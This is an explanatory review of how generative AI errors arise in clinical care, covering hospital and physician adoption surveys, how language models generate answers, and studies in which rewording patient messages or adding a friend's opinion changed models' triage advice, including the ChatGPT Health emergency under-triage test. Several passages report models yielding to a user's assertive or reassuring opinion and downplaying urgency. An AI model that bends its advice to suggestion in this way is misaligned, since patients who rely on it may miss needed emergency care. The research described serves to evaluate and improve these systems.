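# Generative AI in clinical care: how its errors depend on context, and how clinicians and patients under pressure can understand its output

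## How generative AI is used in care, and how an error reaches a patient

Generative artificial intelligence (generative AI) is software that produces new text, speech or images. In health care it mostly means large language models (LLMs) and the products built on them, such as the chatbot ChatGPT. LLMs learn from very large amounts of text and produce an answer piece by piece from whatever text they receive. Older decision aids for clinicians typically returned one fixed result, such as a risk score for sepsis, whereas an LLM returns sentences that somebody has to read before deciding what to do.

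### Five uses, and how common they are

The most widespread use of generative AI in hospitals is drafting clinical notes. Software called an ambient scribe records a consultation and drafts the note from the recording. *Accelerating ambient AI scribe enterprise-scale deployment*, the Cleveland Clinic's account of its rollout, describes the routine. The patient consents to the recording, the draft appears in the electronic health record (EHR, the software that holds a patient's notes, results and orders), and the clinician reviews, edits and signs it.

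LLMs also summarize long charts, for example when one nurse hands a patient over to the next. They draft replies to messages that patients send through a hospital's website or app. Clinicians ask them about diagnosis and treatment, through either a general chatbot or a medical product such as OpenEvidence. Patients also ask chatbots medical questions with no clinician involved.

In *Generative AI adoption is more widespread than predictive AI at US hospitals*, Richwine, Everson and Nong (2026) estimate that 77% of US hospitals used generative AI, after weighting the answers of 2,203 hospitals to a survey that ran from April to October 2025. They give 32% for the year before, but that figure comes from a paper on tools built into electronic health records, so it is probably fairer to compare it with the 61% of hospitals that had such built-in tools in 2025. The American Medical Association's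 *2026 Physician Survey on Augmented Intelligence* (2026) covers individual doctors' use of AI of every kind. In January and February 2026, 72% of the physicians who answered used at least one application in their practice. The association's headline figure of 81% also includes the 9% who were unsure which tools their practice offered.

The table sets the two surveys side by side.

| Use | Share of US hospitals, 2025 | Share of US physicians, early 2026 |
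|---|---|---|
| Notes | 73% (ambient scribes) | 28% (billing codes, charts or visit notes) |
| Chart summaries | 33% (nursing handoff); 26% (transfer from another care setting) | 28% |
| Drafts of messages to patients | 42% | 19% |
| Advice to clinicians | 54% (decision support, generative or older predictive AI) | 39% (summaries of research and standards of care); 17% (help with diagnosis) |
| Advice to patients | 32% (the hospital's own chatbot) | not comparable |

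The first column includes any hospital that uses the tool, even on only one ward, so it is a poor guide to how many notes or messages the tool drafts. Other countries may be well behind. *Ambient AI in primary care*, an August 2025 survey of 1,003 British general practitioners, found that 14% used an ambient scribe and another 39% planned to start soon.

Patients have started using generative AI on their own, without waiting for hospitals to provide it. KFF (2026), a US health policy organisation, found in May 2026 that 29% of adults use AI tools for health information at least monthly, up from 17% two years earlier. OpenAI's *AI as a Healthcare Ally* (2026) reports that, by the company's own count, more than 40 million people a day ask ChatGPT a health question, and that seven in ten health conversations in the United States take place outside clinic hours, defined as 8am to 5pm. That share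 is about what an even spread across the week would produce, since 63% to 73% of hours fall outside those times, depending on whether weekends count as clinic days. Still, most of these people are reading the answer when their doctor's office is closed.

### How a language model produces an answer

An LLM processes text as tokens, which are words or fragments of words and average about three quarters of an English word. The prompt is the text the model receives before it answers. It usually includes more than the user typed, such as instructions from the company or hospital that runs the product, earlier turns of the conversation, and sometimes pages from a web search. It can also include parts of a medical record. US users have been able to connect their medical records to ChatGPT since July 2026, according to OpenAI's *Launching Health in ChatGPT* (2026).

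The model uses the prompt to compute a probability for every token that could come next. The software picks one, adds it to the text, and repeats the computation on the longer text until the answer is complete. Many current models write out their working in this way before producing the answer.

The same question can get different answers because products commonly choose each next token at random, with likelier tokens chosen more often, instead of always taking the likeliest. For example, suppose that after the words "You should go to", a model assigns a probability of 70% to "the emergency department" and 30% to "your own doctor" (the numbers are invented, and each phrase is treated as one token). Of ten people who type the same question, about seven will get the first answer and three the second. The model then computes the rest of the answer from text that includes the chosen phrase, so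 an answer that begins with "your own doctor" will tend to continue with reasons why an ordinary appointment is enough.

*The arc of uncertainty across clinicians’ interactions with AI* (Hunton, The and Ilgen, 2026), an essay on how doctors use these tools, lists this variability among the features that separate LLMs from older decision aids. It adds that the way a clinician frames the question also affects the output. Output also varies because companies replace the model behind a product while keeping the product's name, so a test result applies only to the version in use on the date of the test.

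Calculating these probabilities does not involve checking facts. The probabilities reflect how well a token fits the text before it, given the patterns in the training data. True statements often fit well, which is a large part of why LLMs are right as often as they are. But a sentence with the wrong dose may fit nearly as well as the same sentence with the right one. A junior doctor who is unsure of a dose tends to hesitate or hedge, and the listener notices, whereas an LLM's prose is equally smooth whether the dose is right or wrong. Hunton and colleagues point out that even an answer with appropriate references may state a plan without indicating how uncertain it is or which alternatives exist.

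Readers respond to how smooth the output sounds. The problem is one of calibration, which is how well stated confidence, or a reader's trust, matches how often the output is right. *What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know* (Steyvers, Tejeda and colleagues, 2024) tested models that are now old and found that people generally overestimated how accurate the answers were. The team call the difference between what a model knows and what people think it knows the "calibration gap", according to their university, UC Irvine (2025). They also found that explanations can narrow the gap if they convey how uncertain the model is.

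The best-known public warning on the subject is ECRI's *Misuse of AI chatbots tops annual list of health technology hazards*. ECRI, a US non-profit patient safety organisation, ranked chatbot misuse first of ten hazards for 2026, ahead of sudden losses of access to hospital computer systems. It argues that general chatbots are neither regulated as medical devices nor validated for medical use, that they produce text by predicting sequences of words, and that they give confident answers even when those answers are unreliable. In one test, ECRI asked a chatbot whether the return electrode used in electrosurgery, the pad through which current leaves the patient's body, could be placed over the shoulder blade. The chatbot approved the placement, which would have put the patient at risk of burns.

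ECRI's *Examining the Greatest Health Technology Threats of 2026* extends the concern to questions that hardly seem medical, such as which supplies to buy. ECRI bases its ranking on incident investigations, reporting databases and its own testing, but its announcement gives examples without an error rate. The Betsy Lehman Center's *AI chatbots top ECRI’s list of health technology hazards for 2026* notes that the testing covered only general chatbots, not products made for health such as ChatGPT Health and OpenEvidence.

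### Input, model, reader

A patient can be harmed by errors in what goes into the model, what the model does with it, or what the reader does with the output. These errors need different fixes. For example, improving the model doesn't help if the error was that nobody entered a symptom.

Errors can start with the input. An ambient scribe captures the whole conversation without ranking it, so a passing remark and a decisive symptom are given equal weight. A doctor who types only three lines into a chatbot may leave out a finding that counts against the diagnosis they already favour, which Hunton and colleagues describe as human bias in what gets entered. Patients often cannot know which details matter. Researchers study such failures with vignettes, which are short written patient cases for testing a person or a model. They may then change the input in a way that should not change the right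 answer, such as adding a spelling mistake, and see whether the answer changes anyway. This kind of change is called a perturbation.

A good clinician asks questions when a patient's history is incomplete, but LLMs often fail to. *CARE-BENCH* (Hua, Na and Ayubcha, 2026) tested eleven models on triage, the decision about how urgently a patient needs care and where, using 500 purpose-built cases in which a patient discloses information in stages. Under-triage recommends less urgent care than the case needs, and over-triage recommends more urgent care. The models were given a short instruction to be brief, safe and action-oriented. Where the right step was to ask for more information, only 33.5% of their answers kept to that step, and many recommended care too early. One weakness of the design is that GPT-5.5 both helped to write the cases and sorted the answers into categories, though people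 reviewed the cases and audited a sample of the sorting.

Most of the model's own errors in a note or summary are hallucinations or omissions. A hallucination is a statement that the source material does not support, such as a note that the patient "denies chest pain" when nobody asked about chest pain. An omission is relevant information in the source that the output leaves out, such as the patient's remark that she stopped taking her blood thinner last week. How often AI scribes make either error depends heavily on the product and on who is counting, but about a third of the British GPs who used a scribe reported errors often or always. Omissions are harder for a reader to notice because nothing on the screen indicates them, so someone has to remember what should be there.

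A clinician reading the output may miss an error because of automation bias or anchoring. Automation bias is the tendency to accept a machine's suggestion over contrary evidence or one's own better judgment. Anchoring is giving too much weight to an early or prominent piece of information. It also occurs without any machine, but a ready-made draft is both early and prominent. Hunton and colleagues offer a plausible account of how this happens in a doctor's mind. Uncertainty normally causes discomfort, and doctors report that they "perk up" in response and look harder. A confident answer can remove the discomfort without resolving the clinical question. Asking a colleague carries less of this risk, because colleagues show doubt and ask follow-up questions. Doctors are also most likely to consult an LLM on problems at the edge of their own knowledge, where they are least able to recognize that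 it is wrong.

An answer can fail its reader even when every sentence in it is true. On 20 May 2026 Hua and colleagues asked ChatGPT-5.5 what to do about feeling dizzy, without giving other details. The reply advised sitting or lying down, then listed a dozen warning signs that should prompt an emergency call, then common harmless causes. The questions that would have settled which of these applied came last. Hua and colleagues say that asking those questions was the one right next step, though a clinician could reasonably defend putting the signs of a stroke first. Whichever view is right, a dizzy user has to find an instruction in nearly 200 words that mix three kinds of advice.

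### How many errors get through

A simple relation ties these parts together:

errors reaching patients = outputs × error rate × (1 − share caught by the reader)

Suppose a clinic produces 1,000 AI-drafted notes, and 50 of them contain one important error each. If the clinicians who sign the notes catch 80% of the errors, 10 get through. If the same clinicians are in a hurry and catch only 60%, 20 get through. The harm doubles even though the model hasn't changed, assuming the errors are equally serious. To get back to 10 by improving the model alone, its developer would have to halve the error rate, from 5% to 2.5%.

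Even careful readers miss twice as many errors if the share they catch falls from 95% to 90%, because the share they miss rises from 5% to 10%.

The relation assumes that the share of errors clinicians catch does not depend on the error rate, but it probably does. Suppose, again with invented numbers, that a new model reduces important errors from 50 to 20 per 1,000 notes, and that clinicians, who now see errors less often, relax and catch only half. Ten errors still reach patients, as before. The errors that a better model still makes may also be subtler. So even a carefully measured error rate is not enough to work out how many errors reach patients. That also requires measuring the share that clinicians catch.

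The hospital surveys count institutions, so they are of little help in estimating the number of outputs. The share of errors caught is even harder to know, and there are reasons to doubt that it is high everywhere. In the American Medical Association survey, 27% of physicians had received no training in AI from any source, and only 11% of those with some training said they had had a lot. The relation also assumes that someone reads the output before it takes effect. That will not always be true of agents, which are programs that carry out tasks in other software. OpenAI announced agents for health care in November 2026 in *More ways to move care forward with ChatGPT for Healthcare*. An agent may change a record before anyone sees the mistake.

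### What pressure does to the reader

To check a draft, the reader holds each statement in mind, recalls or looks up what the patient said, and compares the two, while keeping track of what is still missing. This draws on working memory, the small store in which people keep information while they use it. Cognitive load is the demand that a task makes on that store. In *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI and clinical reasoning, Sánchez (2026) puts the capacity of working memory at about four chunks of information. A chunk is whatever a person has learned to treat as one item, so an experienced cardiologist may hold a whole syndrome as one chunk where a student needs five.

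An interruption also takes up working memory. A doctor who takes a phone call halfway through a note may return to the right line but forget the comparison she was making. Sánchez also reports that vigilance, the ability to keep watching for something rare, declines with fatigue, interruption and heavy caseloads. Clinicians need vigilance to catch an important error in a mostly correct note, and Hunton and colleagues cite decades of research in which people were unreliable at supervising automated systems over long periods.

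Tired and interrupted clinicians probably catch fewer AI errors. Hunton and colleagues write that time scarcity, lack of sleep, burnout and overload "may" make inaccurate answers harder to recognise. Both publications summarise older research on people at work in general, and neither measures how much the share of errors that clinicians catch in an LLM's output falls under these conditions. Experiments that give clinicians time limits could test the effect of time pressure.

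Patients have the same limited working memory as clinicians, and are often afraid or in pain as well. Many also know less to check an answer against. Hua and colleagues quote a national assessment, published in 2006, in which only 12% of US adults had proficient health literacy. Length matters too, since they estimate that an average adult takes about a minute to read a 225-word answer, before any checking. In the KFF poll, 44% of adults were not confident that they could tell true from false health information from a chatbot. Among those who use AI for health at least monthly, 69% were confident, against 51% of the rest. The poll did not test whether the frequent users were better at it. They may have learned to spot errors, or they may only have grown used to the tone. For some users, nobody else will look at the answer. In KFF's *1 in 3 Adults Are Turning to AI Chatbots for Health Information*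 (2026), 19% of people who had used AI for health information said the cost of seeing a provider was a major reason.

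## The same patient described in different words

Patients with the same complaint describe it in different ways. One writes that her stomach hurts, another that it really hurts, and a third that it is maybe a bit sore and probably nothing. A good doctor tries to recognize the same complaint in all three. If a language model gives them different advice, the patients most at risk are probably those who are frightened or in pain, because they are the least likely to write a calm, orderly account.

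### A test with 6,232 descriptions

In *Sense and Sensitivity* (September 2026), Gourabathina, Zhang and colleagues, most of them at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, compared five models with practising physicians on this point. Their 1,954 original cases were questions from a medical forum on Reddit, messages from cancer patients with a summary of each patient's record, short scenarios from a test of clinical judgment, and exam-style questions, many about skin disease. GPT-4o, an OpenAI model from 2024, rewrote the cases in up to four ways, which brought the total to 6,232 scenarios, including the originals.

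One of the rewrites swaps the patient's gender, so that "he" becomes "she" and a father becomes a mother. Another removes it, so that "a 66-year-old man" becomes "a 66-year-old patient" and "he" becomes "they". The team first used a keyword list to exclude cases in which sex obviously matters, such as those that mention pregnancy or the prostate.

Two more rewrites change the patient's tone. The team applied them only to the forum posts and the cancer messages, because the other sources contain nothing in the patient's own voice. The colourful version adds mild emphasis, so "My arms sometimes hurt when I sneeze" becomes "My arms really sometimes hurt when I sneeze". The uncertain version adds hedges such as "I think", "maybe" or "a bit". The instructions for both allowed at most one or two such words per sentence.

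Physicians and models then answered the same three yes/no questions. Should the patient manage the problem at home? Should the patient come to a clinic, urgent care or an emergency department? Does the patient need a medical resource, such as a blood test, a scan or a referral? More than one answer can be yes. For example, a cancer patient with new joint pain might take a painkiller at home and book a visit with the oncology team.

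Three physicians read the original version of a case, and their majority vote on each question served as the correct answer for both the original and its rewrites. No physician saw two versions of the same case. The ten physicians had an average of 12 years of experience and produced 7,356 annotations covering about a third of the cases. The models produced 226,191 responses. Each model answered three times, with the randomness in its choice of tokens set low or to zero, and its majority answer was used, so chance explains little of the results that follow.

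### How far the advice moved

On the original text, GPT-4o matched the standard about as often as individual physicians did (91.7% of decisions against 90.5%), although the physicians' own votes had helped set that standard. When the patient wrote in a colourful tone, GPT-4o's accuracy fell by 10.1 percentage points.

The tone rewrites cover only two of the four sources, so the 10.1-point drop does not apply to the 91.7% score. On those two sources, GPT-4o's score fell from about 90% to about 80%, and the physicians' fell from about 89% to about 84%. The rewriting may have changed the meaning of some cases, and for those cases a different answer would not be an error. Or the physicians' score may have dropped only because new readers, who had no vote in setting the standard, judged the rewritten versions.

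Gourabathina and colleagues therefore repeated the analysis on stable cases, those in which the physicians' majority advice was the same for both versions. The table gives the changes in percentage points. The last column averages the study's results for the three decisions.

| Reader | Accuracy on original text, all cases | Change on stable cases, all four rewrites | Change on stable cases, colourful tone only |
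|---|---|---|---|
| Physicians | 90.5% | +0.8 | +0.9 |
| GPT-4o | 91.7% | −3.6 | −5.4 |
| Qwen2.5-32B | 89.9% | −13.0 | −14.8 |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 89.7% | −3.5 | −3.9 |
| DeepSeek-R1-32B | 78.1% | −14.2 | −13.7 |
| MedGemma-27B | 74.2% | −1.3 | −0.3 |

About half of GPT-4o's drop in accuracy under a colourful tone remains after the check. The drop was largest when the question was whether the patient should come in. Of 197 stable cases, GPT-4o got about 187 right in the original wording and about 171 in the colourful one. The uncertain tone lowered its accuracy about as much overall, while the gender rewrites lowered it by only 1 or 2 points.

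The physicians appear steady partly because the check keeps only cases in which their majority answer was the same for both versions. It doesn't filter cases by the models' answers, so the gap between +0.8 and −3.6 probably overstates how much steadier doctors are. The models' losses are still informative, because each model is compared with itself on the same cases. Before the filter, the physicians' majority answer differed between the two versions in 9% to 27% of the cases with a tone rewrite, depending on the question. Some of that must be ordinary disagreement between doctors, since different people read the two versions. A second panel reading the unchanged text would have shown how much.

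On the visit question, DeepSeek-R1-32B lost between 21 and 24 points under each of the four rewrites. (The study's summary table gives the average as 12.5, but the detailed figures average 22.5, so 12.5 is probably a misprint.) A patient's gender and tone are unlikely to matter equally, so the model may have reacted to something that all the rewrites share, such as traces of GPT-4o's editing. A neutral rewrite, with new words but the same gender and tone, would have helped to settle this. Even on the original text, DeepSeek-R1-32B and MedGemma-27B both scored below the roughly 84% to 86% they would have got by always giving the most common answer.

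Most models were about equally accurate for patients who were originally female and originally male, so the gender results do not show a general bias against women. The exception was MedGemma-27B, which was 8.5 points less accurate for women on the visit question before any rewriting.

### Two added words

In one of the cancer cases, a patient has had difficulty and pain when swallowing for a week, and asks whether to worry.

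| | Original | Uncertain rewrite |
|---|---|---|
| Symptom | "I've been experiencing difficulty swallowing" | "I've been experiencing some difficulty swallowing" |
| Question | "Is this a side effect of my treatment" | "Is this likely a side effect of my treatment" |
| Physicians' majority | Visit, and a test or referral | Visit, and a test or referral |
| GPT-4o, DeepSeek-R1-32B, MedGemma-27B and Qwen2.5-32B | Visit, and a test or referral | Neither |

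The rewrite adds "some" and "likely", and four of the five models stop recommending that anyone see the patient. The physicians wanted to see the patient with either wording, although "some difficulty" could be read as milder than "difficulty", and "likely" as suggesting a harmless explanation.

Hedging had the opposite effect with a forum post about stomach pain after a spicy lunch. The physicians saw no need for a test or referral in either version. All five models agreed on the original, but recommended one when the patient sounded less sure. So a developer can't correct for anxious patients by making a model a fixed amount more cautious. Across the whole benchmark, most models recommended unnecessary care more often than the physicians did, and the rewrites often made this worse. With some rewrites, though, Qwen2.5-32B missed much more of the care that patients needed.

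Gourabathina and colleagues chose these two cases as illustrations, so they can't be used to estimate how often such reversals happen. The study also leaves out much of ordinary use. A model wrote the rewrites, no clinician worked with the models' advice, and the yes/no questions did not allow answers such as "come in if it is no better by Friday". The required form of answer can itself change the advice, as the next case in this reference shows. All five models date from 2024 or 2025.

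In *A Multi-Domain Red Teaming Framework for Safety, Robustness, and Fairness Evaluation* (2026), Feier, Kocaman and colleagues at John Snow Labs, which sells AI software for health care, tested eleven models on 690 scenarios. Some of the models were somewhat newer, though none were from 2026. The researchers had edited some of the scenarios to change the wording, alter the patient's demographic details, drop context or add a contradiction. On a scale from 0 to 1, GPT-5 averaged 0.979 and GPT-4o 0.948. These averages cover everything from billing to ethics and do not isolate the effect of wording, so GPT-5's higher score does not establish that it handles rewording better. GPT-5 did the first round of scoring, including of its own answers, and people reviewed about a tenth of the total.

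In that study, errors on questions of equity rose by 10% to 20% when the demographic details changed. Sympathetic phrasing also misled the scoring model, which gave too much credit to sympathetic answers that left out a safety step.

### Misspelled and missing words

Misspellings seem to do less damage than one might expect. *Performance of Large Language Models Under Input Variability in Health Care Applications* (Joshi, 2026) cites an estimate that about 14% of health searches contain typing errors. The experiment added typing errors to text, replaced words with others that sound alike ("decease" for "disease"), and removed words. A version of GPT, a version of Llama, and BlueBERT, an older and smaller kind of language model, then judged the emotion in tweets, sorted medical abstracts by type of disease, and answered questions about a clinical note.

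In 151 of 270 comparisons, performance improved or fell by less than 5%. In 15, it fell by more than half, and 12 of those involved GPT. Removing words reduced performance the most, probably because the right answer may depend on the missing word. People create a similar problem when they leave out a symptom while asking a chatbot for help, as a later case describes.

Some of the improvements are misleading. One abstract described gallbladder cancer, whose official label in the dataset was "digestive system disease". The model labelled the undamaged text as a tumour, which counted as wrong. Its score went up when the text was damaged because it could no longer read words such as "cancer" and "carcinoma", and so chose the official label. None of the three tasks involved advising a patient, so the results are at best indirect evidence about triage.

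Changing sentence structure may cause more model errors than changing single words. Alkaeed (2026), in *When Large Language Models Fail in Healthcare*, tested older models such as GPT-3.5 and Llama 3 on reworded medical exam questions. Simple word substitutions often had little effect, while reordering sentences caused more errors. One question described a 72-year-old smoker with a productive cough, wheezing and a barrel-shaped chest. The model correctly answered chronic obstructive pulmonary disease, a long-term lung disease common in smokers. When the sentence was reordered, it answered pulmonary edema, or fluid in the lungs.

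### Why wording could change advice

Any word in a prompt, even a filler word like "really", can shift the probabilities behind a model's answer, and with a yes/no question a small shift can reverse the advice. Suppose a model is asked whether a patient should come in and gives "yes" a probability of 60%, but adding one word to the prompt lowers this to 40% (invented numbers). If the randomness is set low, the software almost always picks the more likely answer. The patient is then told yes or no depending on that one word, with no sign that the probabilities were close.

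If this were the whole explanation, advice should change mostly in close cases. The MIT results only partly fit that prediction. Physicians disagreed most about home care and least about visits, yet GPT-4o's advice changed most on visits. A case that is clear to doctors may still be a close call for a model, but the study recorded only the model's answers, not their probabilities, so it can't show whether that happened.

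It is also unclear why a given word pushes the advice in a particular direction. Gourabathina and colleagues suggest that training may be the cause. Companies train chatbots to be helpful and harmless and to give answers people prefer, which is different from learning to weigh an unnecessary scan against a missed diagnosis. This might explain why chatbots tend to recommend too much care. Testing this would require comparing the same model before and after that training, which the MIT team did not do.

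A user's suggestions may also sway a model's answer. *Susceptibility of Large Language Models to User-Driven Factors in Medical Queries* (2025) found that GPT-4o's accuracy dropped when a prompt presented an outside opinion assertively, and it recommended hedged language. That fits the swallowing case, where "likely" hints at the answer. But a patient who hedged everything would do badly, since GPT-4o scored about 5 points lower in the MIT test when symptoms were hedged. The two findings are compatible if the effect depends on which part the user hedges. It would then help to say "maybe" about a guessed diagnosis but to state symptoms, such as a week of painful swallowing, plainly.

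Pattern matching is the explanation that has been tested most directly. A model may score well on exams because the questions resemble text it has seen, without working through the medicine. Bedi, Jiang and colleagues (2025) tested this in *Fidelity of Medical Reasoning in Large Language Models* by replacing the correct option in exam questions with "None of the other answers". A model that had worked out the diagnosis should choose the new option, while one that relied on familiar pairings of question and answer would no longer have the familiar answer to pick. Gourabathina and colleagues report in their summary of the experiment that accuracy fell substantially.

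That is evidence for pattern matching, but it is weaker than it first appears because the change also makes the question harder. The examinee must now reject every diagnosis on the list instead of recognising one, so medical students would probably lose some points too. The experiment would be more convincing if doctors had also taken the altered exam. Because it changed the answer options, it is also only indirect evidence of why "some" or "likely" in a patient's message would matter.

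Alkaeed blames the reordered-sentence errors on the attention mechanism, the part of a model that determines how strongly each token influences the others. This may be right, but a changed answer alone can't show which part of the computation went wrong. Researchers would have to examine or alter the model's internal workings to find out. In their review *Critique of impure reason*, Sim and Chen (2025) describe "a surprising lack of studies" on how medical language models reason, rather than how often they are right.

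### Are these tests realistic?

Some of the tests above are open to a common objection, that their inputs would never turn up in a clinic and so failing them tells us little about safety. Joshi's harshest settings put typing errors in half of all characters or removed half the words. Alkaeed's method for finding synonyms replaces "auscultation" (listening to the body's sounds) with "stethoscope", producing a sentence no doctor would write. Even the gentle MIT rewrites include "really sometimes hurt". A model might fail because of the odd English rather than the patient's tone.

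The gender rewrites raise a separate problem, because sex can matter in cases that contain none of the excluded keywords. Iron deficiency in a 50-year-old man is a reason to look for bleeding in the gut, while in a 30-year-old woman heavy periods are a more likely cause. A model may be right to give these two patients different advice. *The MedPerturb Dataset* (2025), earlier work by the same group, changed the gender, style and format of patient cases to compare the treatment choices of models and people. It warned that some forms of text may hide or play down clinical information. If that happens, a different treatment choice can be reasonable, because the model or person is working from different clinical information.

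Gourabathina and colleagues reply by comparing models with physicians. They ask whether models change their recommendations when physicians do not, without settling whether a rewrite is strictly irrelevant medically. This handles the iron deficiency example fairly well, because physicians would change their advice too and the case would drop out of the stable set. It works less well for odd English, which people can easily ignore. They also concede that two versions can get the same yes/no advice without being clinically equivalent.

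I would expect the opposite complaint from anyone who has worked on a hospital's message line: the rewrites are too tidy.

Frightened people may write in fragments, in capitals or in a second language, and may not mention chest pain until late in the message. The MIT instructions ruled out capitals and limited emphasis. A better test would have physicians judge real messages that the same patients sent when calm and when frightened, although such pairs would be hard to collect.

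A patient who gets one answer can't know that another wording would have produced a different one. Joshi suggests that software ask the model several versions of a question and combine the answers. For a hurried reader, disagreement between the answers may be more useful than the combined result. If three wordings of the swallowing question produce conflicting answers about whether the patient should come in, the software could show that in one line, with the oncology team's phone number. This would require extra computation, and it would not catch an error that all the versions share. It might also send more people to clinics that are already full, so it would need its own trial.

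## The ChatGPT Health triage test and its replication

On 7 January 2026, OpenAI launched ChatGPT Health, a version of its chatbot for health questions. Two days later, researchers at the Mount Sinai health system in New York began testing its triage advice. They found that it recommended less urgent care than needed in 52% of responses to emergencies, and the figure drew wide press coverage. Another team then gave the same cases to other models and found that the error rate depended heavily on the answer format the models had to use.

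### Sixty cases and four letters

For *ChatGPT Health performance in a structured test of triage recommendations* (2026), Ramaswamy, Tyagi and colleagues wrote 30 patient scenarios, each in two versions. One version contained only symptoms and medical history, and the other added findings such as laboratory results, blood pressure and oxygen level. Each of these 60 vignettes had 16 variants, covering every combination of four factors: whether the patient was Black or white, whether they were a man or a woman, whether they passed on a friend's or relative's opinion, and whether they faced an obstacle to care such as a lack of insurance. The researchers sent each of the 960 prompts in a new conversation between 9 and 11 January, when ChatGPT Health was running on gpt-5-mini, a smaller model in OpenAI's GPT-5 family.

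The prompts looked more like a form than a patient's message. According to the templates in the study's supplement, they asked for an explanation of up to 150 words, a confidence level from 0 to 100%, and one of four letters:

- A: stay at home and watch the symptoms
- B: visit a doctor some time in the coming weeks
- C: get medical attention in 24–48 hours
- D: go straight to an emergency department

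They also told the model to use only the information in the message and to choose a letter even if it would normally ask questions first.

Three physicians independently set the correct letters using published guidelines, and they agreed closely. They accepted only one letter for half of the vignettes (the clear cases) and either of two neighbouring letters for the other half (the edge cases). For example, a suspected blood clot in the leg could be C or D.

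On the clear cases, ChatGPT Health was most accurate in the middle of the scale. It was right in 93% of responses for B cases and 77% for C cases, but only 35% for A cases and 48% for D cases.

### Two conditions behind the headline

In 33 of the 64 responses to clear emergencies, ChatGPT Health chose C instead of D. Those 64 responses came from only four vignettes, each presented in 16 variants. The vignettes covered two conditions, each with and without test results. In the published peer review file, one reviewer objected that the variants hardly changed the advice, so the study's 960 prompts did not amount to 960 separate tests.

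Asthma accounted for 28 of the 33 errors. The patient, a 36-year-old, had been wheezing for 12 hours and had used a rescue inhaler four times. The inhaler gave partial relief according to the supplement, but none according to the article's table. In the version with test results, the patient's oxygen was slightly low and the carbon dioxide in the blood was slightly high. People who breathe fast normally have low carbon dioxide, so a raised level can mean that the patient is tiring and the lungs are starting to fail. In one explanation, ChatGPT Health identified this as an early warning sign but gave more weight to the patient "still speaking in full sentences".

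The other five errors concerned diabetic ketoacidosis, in which a lack of insulin lets acid build up in the blood. All five occurred when the prompt included laboratory results. The explanations identified ketoacidosis, or a pattern that suggested it, but several described the patient's normal potassium or kidney function as reassuring and recommended seeing a doctor soon. When the prompt gave only the same patient's symptoms, all 16 responses were D, the correct answer.

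After the reviewers questioned the small number of emergencies, the Mount Sinai team added four textbook ones: stroke, a severe allergic reaction, bacterial meningitis and a tear in the aorta. ChatGPT Health chose D in all 128 responses. The team ran this test on 27 January, so OpenAI may have updated the product in the meantime.

The rate of missed emergencies therefore depends on which emergencies the calculation includes. It is 52% for the original two conditions, 16% for ketoacidosis alone, and 17% for all six conditions. None of these figures is an estimate of how often the tool misses emergencies among its users, who have many other conditions in different proportions. Ramaswamy and colleagues suggest that ChatGPT Health recognizes classic presentations but fails when urgency depends on how a condition is developing. The asthma explanations fit this account, although two conditions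 are too few to establish it.

ChatGPT Health also over-triaged nonurgent cases in 83 of 128 responses, mostly by recommending a routine appointment to someone who could stay at home. It never recommended an emergency department for these cases. Over-triage was much less common when the prompt included test results (22 of 64 responses) than when it didn't (61 of 64).

Some of these errors are debatable. In one case, the patient had a mild sore throat. When the case included a negative test for strep, a bacterial infection, ChatGPT Health always recommended staying at home. Without the test result, it usually recommended seeing a doctor to check for strep. The correct answer in both versions was A, staying at home, but a doctor without the result might well want the test too.

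### A reassuring friend

In half of the variants, the patient passed on someone else's opinion, such as "My friend said it's nothing serious". Some of these remarks were falsely reassuring and others falsely alarming. In the edge cases, the recommendation shifted in 8 of 240 responses without a remark (3.3%) and in 32 of 240 with one (13.3%).

Girish Nadkarni, a co-author of the study, overstated the result when he told Fox News that a relative's reassurance made the system "nearly 12 times more likely to downplay the patient's symptoms". The 12 is an odds ratio from a statistical model, while the share of responses that shifted rose fourfold. Of the 40 responses that shifted, 32 with a remark and eight without, only 21 shifted towards less urgent care. Of the 32 with a remark, 30 were still within the range that physicians accepted. The remarks had no significant effect on under-triage in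 the clear cases.

Even so, a patient on the borderline between C and D could stay home that night because of a friend's guess. Race, sex and obstacles to care had no significant effect on the advice, but the test was too small to rule out a meaningful difference between Black and white patients.

### The crisis banner

ChatGPT Health can display a banner that reads "Help is available" and links to 988, the US suicide and crisis line. One vignette described a 27-year-old who had thought about taking an overdose and wanted help. The banner appeared in all 16 responses when the prompt contained only symptoms, but in none when the prompt also included normal blood results, which have no bearing on the risk of suicide.

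The researchers then tested more scenarios involving patients with suicidal thoughts, for a total of seven. The banner appeared in 41 of the 224 responses, and ten of the 14 vignettes never triggered it. Laboratory results did not always suppress the banner. For a patient whose antidepressants had failed, it appeared in all 16 responses when the vignette included results and in only 7 of 16 when it did not.

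Ramaswamy and colleagues also describe the banner as inverted relative to clinical risk, because it appeared less reliably when the patient had a method in mind. The counts in the supplement only weakly support this. The banner appeared in 16 of 96 responses to patients with a method and in 23 of 96 to patients with active suicidal thoughts but no method, and a single scenario accounts for each number. The evidence that the banner is unreliable is much stronger, and when it fails to appear, someone in crisis would have no way of knowing that it should have.

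### The same cases in other formats

Fraile Navarro, Sheng and colleagues (2026) argue in *Evaluation format, not only model capability, shapes measured triage failure* that the Mount Sinai prompt was closer to an exam than to the way people use a chatbot. ChatGPT Health was unavailable in their region, so they tested general models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google. Their results can therefore show how much the format matters for those models, but not how ChatGPT Health would have answered in another format.

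They first wrote their own version of the asthma case and varied only the answer format. GPT-5.2 recommended emergency care in 4 of 25 runs when it had to choose a letter, and in all 25 when it could answer in its own words. Gemini 3.1 Pro went from 0 to 25 and Gemini 3 Flash from 6 to 25, while two Claude models recommended emergency care every time in both formats. An earlier version of the paper concluded from these first tests that the test format, "not model capability", caused the failures.

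They then tested the original 60 vignettes on six models, and the result went in the opposite direction. They used only the plain variant of each vignette, in which the patient is a white man, no friend offers an opinion, and he faces no obstacle to care. A language model rewrote the vignettes in a patient's voice. A physician compared every rewrite with the original, and the team replaced eight rewrites, several because they had softened the signs of urgency.

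The table shows how often each original emergency vignette led to the correct advice to go to the emergency department. Two language models scored the free-text answers, and "or" marks the cases where their counts differed.

| Vignette | ChatGPT Health, original format | Six models, original format | Six models, patient wording, free text | Six models, patient wording, one letter |
|---|---|---|---|---|
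| Asthma, with test results | 3 of 16 | 12 of 12 | 7 or 8 of 12 | 12 of 12 |
| Asthma, symptoms only | 1 of 16 | 4 of 12 | 0 of 12 | 2 of 12 |
| Ketoacidosis, with test results | 11 of 16 | 12 of 12 | 12 of 12 | 12 of 12 |
| Ketoacidosis, symptoms only | 16 of 16 | 12 of 12 | 3 or 6 of 12 | 12 of 12 |
| Emergencies under-triaged | 52% | 17% | 50% | 21% |

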